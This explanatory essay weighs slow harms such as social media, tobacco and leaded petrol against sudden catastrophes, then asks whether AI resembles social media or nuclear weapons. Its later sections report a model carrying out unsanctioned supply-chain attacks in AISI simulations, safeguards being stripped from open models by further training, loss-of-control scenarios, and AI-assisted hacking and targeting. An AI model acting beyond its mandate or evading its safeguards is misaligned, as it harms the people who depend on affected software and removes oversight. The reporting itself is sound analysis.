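Haidt also thinks studies of individuals miss much of the harm. A girl who gives up Instagram while all her friends stay on it may become lonelier, even if the whole class would be happier without it. He therefore favours rules for whole groups, such as phone-free schools and no social media before 16.

The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a review of the book for Nature that researchers have spent years looking for the large effects Haidt describes and have found either small associations or none. She says studies that follow young people over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. She worries that blaming phones will distract people from other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and discrimination, and from the shortage of mental health care.

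Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks claims as large as Haidt's need much better evidence. In 2019 he and Amy Orben analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Eating potatoes was about as strongly associated with well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that the analysis had combined all kinds of screen use and both sexes, and that the association is considerably stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

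The 0.4% sounds smaller than it is, because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average. This difference is still small and might not be causal. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health.

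Haidt makes a good point about groups, and there is some evidence to test it against. Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that didn't. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, and more of them said poor mental health was harming their academic work.

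This supports Haidt's view that social media does harm. But even though the whole college got Facebook at about the same time, the effect was no larger than the gain when individuals left Facebook in 2018. That is some evidence against the idea that studies of individuals miss most of the harm. However, Facebook had no endless video feed in 2004, and college students are older than the children Haidt is most worried about.

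### The states' case against Meta

In 2023, 29 American states made a legal version of Haidt's argument when they sued Meta in federal court. They alleged that Meta had deliberately designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The day before the trial, the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) called Meta's services "a dangerous product for young users".

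The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued the case. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and cared most about how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on safety and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, but the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, and the judge had approved it by the next day.

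The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts it at about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and making payments of their own. Even if Meta pays the full amount, the average yearly payment will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

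Several of the terms match the mechanisms that researchers have proposed:

- Meta will mute most notifications to users under 18 during school hours, which should reduce interruptions.
- It will block teenagers from scrolling or posting between midnight and 6 a.m., and limit them to two hours a day in total, unless a parent agrees otherwise.
- It will let them choose a feed that the ranking software doesn't personalise.

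The limits don't apply to direct messages, so teenagers can still talk to their friends, though messages can interrupt homework or sleep as well.

The settlement is weak evidence that Meta's services harm young people. It ended the trial before the jury could decide, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing even if it thinks the claims are wrong. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought such a sum very unlikely. The states' claims also weren't only about harm, since a company can break the law by misleading parents about a risk that turns out to be small.

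### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than the American states. Since 10 December 2025 it has required ten services, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to 50 million Australian dollars, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

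The eSafety Commissioner surveyed about 1,000 families before the law took effect and three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on one of these services fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or in what they did offline. They used messaging services and online games more often, and more parents were unaware that their children were using social media.

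Many children still had accounts, and half of them said the service hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* identifies this as the most important figure in the evaluation.

A smaller study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), followed 408 adolescents over a similar period and found even less change. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among younger children. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted services, some through fake accounts or accounts belonging to friends and family. This share is much higher than the 42.1% partly because children can use a service without their own account,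 and partly because the smaller study left out children aged 10 and 11.

We can learn a lot from these results about enforcement, but very little about what social media does to children. If losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for American adults, the average across all children would rise by only about 0.009 standard deviations, because only about 10% of children stopped having an account. That change is far too small to detect in a survey of 1,000 families.

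One early sign fits Haidt's argument about groups. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If this share keeps falling, children may find it easier to stay off social media without losing friends.

Better evidence may come from a study described in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which will follow young Australians' thinking abilities and mental health through four rounds of surveys. The study has no results yet, and it can reveal much about either only if social media companies start removing more of the accounts.

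## Is slow, widespread harm less dangerous than immediate killing?

Tobacco kills about as many people every eleven days as the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did by the high estimate. Cigarettes don't kill immediately, so anyone who ranks dangers by how fast they kill has to explain why tobacco belongs below the bomb. A reasonable explanation is that people can notice slow harm and stop it, but they have often taken decades to do so.

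### Why sudden killing might be worse

The best defence of the first premise concerns the effects on people other than the victim, since a quick death is no worse for the victim than a slow one.

If a product kills 1,000 people a year, the first year's deaths give others a reason to look for the cause. If they take five years to find and remove it, 5,000 people die. When a bomb kills 100,000 people in a morning, nobody can learn from the first death in time to prevent the rest.

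Sudden killing in one place also destroys the means of helping survivors. The Hiroshima bomb killed or injured most of the city's doctors and nurses, so many wounded people got no treatment. The same number of deaths spread across the world over eleven days would not close any hospitals. A country that lost a tenth of its people in a day might also lose its government and food supply, and then many more would die.

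Some disasters also allow no recovery. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as extinction, an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation.

These are good reasons to fear nuclear war, but the speed of a harm is only a rough guide to whether they apply. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and it could take decades to establish. The chance to learn from early deaths makes slow harm less dangerous only if people do learn from them.

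### Tobacco and the two bombs

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). That is about 19,200 deaths a day. The table shows how long tobacco takes to match the two estimates of deaths from the atomic bombs.

| What is compared | Low estimate, 110,000 deaths | High estimate, 210,000 deaths |
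|---|---|---|
| All tobacco deaths | 6 days | 11 days |
| Deaths from second-hand smoke only | 25 days | 48 days |
| Years of life lost to all tobacco | 23 days | 44 days |

The second row accounts for the objection that smokers choose to smoke. The third adjusts for age, since the bombs killed many children and tobacco mostly kills older people. It uses rough guesses of 40 years of life lost per bomb victim and 10 per tobacco victim. With either adjustment, the figure is still under two months.

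Comparing tobacco's death toll with that of 1945 also leaves out a future nuclear war, which people fear more than a repeat of 1945. In the largest war modelled in the 2022 study, 5.3 billion people would be at risk of starvation. Tobacco would take more than 750 years to kill that many people at its present rate.

Tobacco use shows that a slow harm can continue long after people can see it. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. According to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report*, the number of tobacco users has fallen by 120 million since 2010, but one adult in five still uses tobacco.

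Governments know how to reduce tobacco use. WHO considers tax the most cost-effective way to do it, but only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's population, tax tobacco at the level WHO recommends. Most smokers who know the dangers want to quit, but nicotine is very addictive, and companies make money by selling it.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a harder case for the defender, because for decades most people did not know it was harming them.

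In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines knocking. The company and its partner DuPont sold the mixture as "Ethyl Gasoline", without the word "lead" on the label. Workers at the plants that made the additive soon began to hallucinate. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that 13 to 15 are known to have died and more than 300 became psychotic.

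Those few, quick deaths led producers to suspend sales and the US Surgeon General to hold a meeting in May 1925 to decide whether the product was safe. Sales then resumed, and the slower poisoning of the public went on for another half century.

A month before the meeting, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted in a speech (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*) that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead.

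The harm was hard to see partly because researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading expert, found lead in the blood of factory workers who did not handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that these workers had been exposed too. He then tested villagers in Mexico and also found lead in them, but they were eating from lead-glazed dishes.

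Clair Patterson, a geochemist, discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Lead kept getting into his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. He then measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-water tuna and layers of Greenland ice, and concluded that modern people, whose lead levels Kehoe had called normal, carried about 100 times as much lead as people did before metalworking began.

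Experiments that pay individuals to leave Facebook have a similar weakness, because most people around them still use it.

According to Needleman, the lead industry was virtually the only source of money for lead research for 50 years, and most of it went to Kehoe, who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Kehoe's rule that only hard facts about harm should count, not expectations of it. This rule gave the industry an advantage because it controlled most of the facts.

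At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe said there was "not the slightest" evidence that drivers or traffic policemen were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. Patterson contradicted him a week later. By Patterson's own account, people from Ethyl had earlier offered him research money to produce results that favoured them. After he refused, he lost two research contracts, and some trustees of his university tried to have him fired.

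The United States first limited lead in petrol for health reasons in December 1973, after a court gave the Environmental Protection Agency 30 days to decide. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that while they were drafting the rule, a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job and an industry delegation told the agency's head that people needed lead to grow properly. Opponents warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rules.

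The removal of lead from petrol was also partly luck. Carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters, so new cars would have needed unleaded petrol even if nobody had worried about health.

Needleman spent much of his career fighting the lead industry, and Bridbord and Hanson were defending their own work, so none of them is neutral. But blood tests support their claims. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, report that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing probably contributed.

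Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021, 99 years after sales began. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that banning it prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. It also says studies suggest leaded petrol lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points.

Scientists are still revising the number of deaths caused by lead from all sources. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives 0.9 million a year, from a 2019 study, WHO's *Exposure to lead* gives 1.5 million for 2021, and WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) gives more than 3.5 million for 2023. Exposure can't have nearly quadrupled in four years, so most of the increase must come from changes in how researchers estimate lead's effects, particularly on the heart.

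The history of lead shows that a lack of proof is weak reassurance when the company selling a product also holds most of the data, as social media companies do. It does not show that social media is harmful. Researchers have no test for exposure to social media comparable to a blood test for lead. Independent researchers have also studied social media far more than they had studied lead in the 1950s, and most of the effects they have found are small.

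### Comparing a rare catastrophe with a constant harm

We can compare a sudden danger with a slow one by multiplying the number of people each would kill by the chance that it happens. This gives the expected number of deaths, the average over many possible futures.

Suppose, using invented numbers, a slow harm kills 200,000 people every year, while a catastrophe that would kill 100 million has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. The catastrophe's expected deaths are 100,000 a year, half as many as the slow harm's.

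Over a century, the slow harm would kill 20 million people. The catastrophe would have about a 90% chance of not happening in that time and about a 10% chance of killing 100 million or more. Someone looking back would therefore usually think the catastrophe had been a false alarm, even if it had been worth worrying about.

The ranking can change completely with the assumptions:

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Worse than the slow harm? |
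|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% | 100 million deaths | 100,000 | No |
| More likely | 1% | 100 million deaths | 1 million | Yes |
| Larger | 0.1% | 5 billion deaths | 5 million | Yes |
| Extinction, counting only deaths | 0.001% | 8 billion deaths | 80,000 | No |
| Extinction, also counting 100 billion future people | 0.001% | 108 billion lives | 1.08 million | Yes |

In the original example, the catastrophe becomes the greater danger once its chance passes 0.2% a year. We can't tell from history whether the chance of nuclear war is above or below that. The world would have had a 92% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war if the annual chance were 0.1%, and still a 44% chance if it were 1%.

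A longer record would help, but only natural risks have one. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord argues that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes, so the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below about 1 in 2,000 per century. We have no comparable reassurance about risks that people created recently.

The example also shows how strong the first premise has to be. A defender could say that a death in a sudden catastrophe should count for more because it damages society's ability to recover. In the original example, each of those deaths would have to count twice as much as a death from the slow harm just to make the two harms equal. That might be justified for a war that destroyed several countries, but it would be much harder to justify for one bomb on one city, which the rest of the world could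 help to rebuild.

Feelings are a poor guide to large numbers of deaths. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020), a chapter of the Hoover Institution's book *Three Tweets to Midnight*, describes research on psychic numbing. People care a great deal about saving one life, but saving 88 lives feels hardly any different from saving 87, and sometimes people care less as the number grows. A person can therefore feel too little about both a nuclear war and 7 million tobacco deaths.

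### Does extinction count for more than its deaths?

The last two rows of the table describe the same event and differ only in what they count. Extinction outranks the slow harm in this example only if it matters more than 2.5 times as much as the deaths it involves.

Extinction might be worse than the death toll alone suggests. If every life has equal value, the value of saving lives rises in proportion to the number at risk, but Slovic and Lin argue that each further life becomes even more valuable to protect when the losses threaten the survival of a whole people, as in genocide. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and they could include far more people than are alive today.

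Not everyone accepts the second reason. If nobody is harmed by never being born, future people don't belong in the calculation. Including them also makes the comparison depend mostly on guesses. Someone who expects a trillion future people could rank a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction above the slow harm, though nobody could check either number.

This dispute may matter less for nuclear weapons than it seems. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he thinks arsenals are likely to grow. A large nuclear war is therefore closer to the third row of the table than to the last two. On those numbers, nuclear war is far more dangerous than the slow harm because of its size and probability, not its speed.

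### Things that make a catastrophe more likely

One of these dangers can also increase the other. EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord includes things that could not cause a catastrophe by themselves. The same idea applies to disasters that fall short of extinction. For example, a false warning from a faulty radar could help start a nuclear war, even though the radar itself kills nobody.

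Ord suggests looking for things that put stress on humanity or on its ability to make good decisions. Damage to people's attention and judgement would qualify if it were large enough.

Even a slight increase in risk can matter. If social media raised the yearly chance of the catastrophe in the third row, which would kill 5 billion people, from 0.1% to 0.101%, it would add 50,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most centuries nobody would die as a result. Social media and nuclear weapons would together cause those deaths, so the two dangers in the original argument partly overlap.

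This kind of calculation is easy to misuse. Multiplying any guess by 5 billion gives an alarming answer, and the guess may have the wrong sign. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a risk factor, for example, but stagnation might also slow the development of dangerous technologies. If social media made nuclear war 1% less likely, then by the same arithmetic it would save 50,000 lives a year.

### Nuclear crises on social media

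Slovic and Lin argue that social media makes nuclear war more likely, mainly by affecting how leaders think. People usually make decisions quickly and intuitively, which works well in daily life but badly when millions of lives depend on the decision. Short posts and striking images encourage quick reactions. Leaders use social media too, so it could push them into ordering an attack before they have thought about the consequences.

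Short posts also suit what the political scientist Michael Mazarr calls imperatives, demands for action that seem so obviously right that nobody considers the results. And a leader can post a threat without consulting advisers or diplomats.

Social media could also reach the people who carry out nuclear orders. Russell Dougherty, who once commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles, thought any debate about using them might have to be kept from the crews who operated them. That would be difficult now that most crew members carry phones. Some might refuse to launch if they saw the debate, and an enemy might use social media to spread doubts among them.

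Such doubts could lead a crew to refuse a mistaken order and prevent a catastrophe, but an enemy that expected refusals might be less afraid to attack. Slovic and Lin say it is unclear how social media would affect people in the chain of command.

The evidence for their main argument is weak. It combines psychological research, mostly on people who were not leading a country in a crisis, with reasonable guesses about how social media affects leaders. They describe no case in which a post changed a nuclear decision. Donald Trump made one of their most striking examples of a reckless threat, to "totally destroy North Korea" if necessary, in a 2017 speech to the United Nations rather than on social media.

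Leaders have made nuclear threats on social media. In December 2016 a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied, also on Twitter, that the story was fictitious. In January 2018 Trump tweeted that his nuclear button was bigger than that of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The two men met in Singapore five months later.

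Neither exchange led to war, but two cases are too few to show whether such posts raise the risk. Asif's case shows that a false story can lead to a nuclear threat, and that another government can quickly correct the story in public.

Slovic and Lin think time pressure distorts nuclear decisions more than anything else. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to a warning is unlikely to read social media in that time, so any effect it has would probably come earlier, while the crisis is building. They mainly propose giving leaders more time and requiring at least two people to agree before a launch, which should reduce the danger from rash decisions, whatever provoked them.

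## Is AI more like social media or more like nuclear weapons?

People who compare AI to social media usually expect slow harm that companies and governments can correct as they learn about it, while people who compare it to nuclear weapons expect a sudden catastrophe that nobody could reverse. If the harm comes slowly, governments can wait for evidence before they restrict AI, but if one mistake could kill millions, they have to act before they have it.

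Both comparisons are somewhat simplified. Famine might cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, and governments took half a century to deal with leaded petrol. "AI" also ranges from homework helpers to software that picks targets for an air force, so different uses may call for different comparisons.

### Why AI might be like the bomb

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the fullest case for the nuclear comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think comparing AI to electricity or the printing press leaves out the danger to national security. They see nuclear, chemical and biological technologies as closer comparisons, because these can make a country stronger and also kill on a huge scale.

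One of their worries is that AI will help a state build weapons its rivals can't counter. For example, AI might become able to detect submarines hidden in the ocean. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can strike back after an attack, so a country whose submarines could suddenly be detected might be tempted to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin, the nerve agent that the insecticide chemist Gerhard Schrader had discovered in 1938. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and the researchers think a similar group could do far worse with AI's help, especially with a contagious disease.

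Finally, people could lose control of AI. Suppose an AI can do first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and a company runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, leaving people little time to notice a mistake. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing each other would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

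Much of this concerns things AI might do, including weapons nobody has built. The paper also retells the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which is weak evidence about AI because people seldom retell the cases where a sceptical scientist was right.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slow loss of control, and it resembles social media more than nuclear weapons. Each step looks sensible at the time. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. People then lose the skills they would need to take those decisions back, and eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy.

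### What the nuclear analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Researchers often borrow concepts from that history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction. They expect states to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to make a rival dominant, and hope the threat of sabotage will deter such projects.

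In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably look just as unfair to that country's rivals. Still, it is encouraging that governments have seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology.

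Hatz argues that the analogy can do all this even though AI and nuclear weapons are very different. The differences matter more when someone wants to copy a nuclear policy, such as international inspections.

The most important difference is probably that software is easy to copy. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can track to some extent, much as they track uranium. But the finished model is a computer file, and if its developer publishes it, anyone can copy it and nobody can get it back. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more on dangerous material.

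Private companies also lead AI development. Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

Most uses of AI are civilian. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. AI has no comparable threshold between civilian and weapons use. The same model might help a chemist find a medicine or a terrorist make a poison, so AI's distinguishability is low, like that of social media.

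| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Fissile material, for every bomb | Advanced chips, mainly for training and running large models | None for ordinary users |
| Main developers | Governments | Companies | Companies |
| Main uses | Military | Civilian, with growing military use | Civilian |
| Spread | Slow and fairly easy to detect | Fast once a developer publishes a model | Already available to billions |
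| Can it act without further human decisions? | Yes, once somebody sets it off | Yes, in some weapons and software agents | Only in ranking and spreading posts |

Most of these differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons, but they don't tell us how much damage it could do.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

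Narayanan and Kapoor think the harm comes mainly from using AI, not from developing it, so slow adoption gives people time to learn and regulate. They think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison except for military AI, which they leave out of their analysis. For accidents, they prefer to compare AI to nuclear power. An accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it, so governments have good reason to be careful.

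Narayanan and Kapoor don't think regulation always works, and social media is their main example of failure. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, but it is very hard to prove that a ranking algorithm harmed somebody. They expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools for detecting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies are good at using their own products, and few rules slow them down. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

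A second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), points out that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. It also says events are already refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting politics or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The evidence it gave didn't yet support that claim. AI had overtaken the typical member of the public at forecasting, but not the best human forecasters. The evidence on persuasion came from debates and a few suicides linked to chatbots. Those deaths are serious, but they don't show that AI is more persuasive than people.

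A stronger objection is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is changing jobs slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. They say the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

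They would rather strengthen defences than restrict AI models. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. Even a few months could be valuable, though, if defenders used them to fix the most serious flaws.

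### The business of social media

In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies face the same five pressures that made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly.

The pressures reinforce one another. A company that sells adverts wants to know as much as possible about its users, so it watches them closely. It can learn more from a chatbot than from a social network, because people ask a chatbot for advice and confide in it. Users then find it hard to leave, since a rival would start without that information. If few people leave, the company has less reason to treat its users well.

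Schneier and Sanders were especially worried about adverts in chatbots. Most people can recognise an advert in a list of search results, but they may not be able to tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. It labels them and says they don't influence the answers, so this is only part of what Schneier and Sanders feared.

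AI can also make social media worse. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that seemed to be using ChatGPT to write their posts. Russian and Iranian influence operations have since used ChatGPT too.

The comparison with social media helps explain why companies might release harmful AI products, but it is little help in estimating how much harm those products could do. Schneier and Sanders, who make the comparison, think the stakes are higher with AI because it will affect how people design products, write laws and diagnose diseases as well as how they communicate.

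### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is a single sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't survive a shock that it would once have withstood. This second type calls into question whether slow harm will stop short of catastrophe, as people who expect slow harm often assume.

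The smaller harms could include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses. These can make each other worse. For instance, people who no longer trust the news may ignore official instructions after a cyberattack.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how modest harms could add up:

1. A country gets through a crisis if at least one of three things still works: its payment system, its emergency services or its public broadcaster.
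2. Each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.
3. AI-related damage then raises each chance to 30%. The chance that all three fail is now 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Each part has become three times as likely to fail, but the country is 27 times as likely to lose all three. In reality the failures would probably be linked, which would make the original risk higher and the relative increase smaller.

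The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. Societies also repair themselves, and Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say how much damage would be too much. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about similar slow harms, such as inequality and the loss of trust, but doubt that these would end civilisation.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared AI to nuclear winter. They warn that treating AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing threat repeats a way of thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. Their comparison isn't perfect, because nuclear winter would follow a war that everyone had noticed, while polarisation and distrust can grow for years without an obvious start.

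*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's worst risks to those of nuclear technology, its effects on work to those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of earlier computers. Using a different comparison for each seems sensible, but it leaves open how serious the worst risks are. The best evidence on that is what people can already do with AI as a weapon.

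### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In one test, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI reported that in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

By December, models could do much more. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. Nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

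The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out. But many schools, hospitals and small firms have nobody watching their networks, so the result is more worrying for them than for a large bank.

Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

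People are already using AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to hack about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and it was spying rather than trying to hurt anyone.

Cyberattacks can contribute to deaths, however. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. The hospital trust later said a long wait for a test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. There is no sign that the criminals needed AI, but AI could let more people carry out attacks like this.

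Safeguards on the leading models may not prevent that for long, because people can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests of cyber ability, open-weight models lagged the best closed models by six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reported a smaller gap, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. If a gap of that size persists, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. AISI cautions that open models might not match the latest jumps in capability so quickly.

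AI can also carry out attacks that nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Choosing targets in war

The best-known evidence on military targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack.

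The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently. Outsiders can't tell how many people died because of the software, since the army might have bombed many of the same buildings without it. But the officers' accounts suggest that the software produced targets much faster than people could.

The United States uses AI for targeting too. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. People checked the software's findings. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project. The department has also asked Anthropic for access to its leading model for "all lawful purposes", which *AI is Not Normal Technology* says could include autonomous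 weapons.

Weaponisation, in the sense of adapting something made for another purpose, would include using a general-purpose model like Claude to choose targets, but not using Lavender, which was reportedly built for war.

Some weapons can already attack without further instructions. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a connection to their operator, though it didn't say whether the drones had killed anyone. In Ukraine, some drones can keep following a target after jamming cuts the signal, but a human pilot has usually chosen that target.

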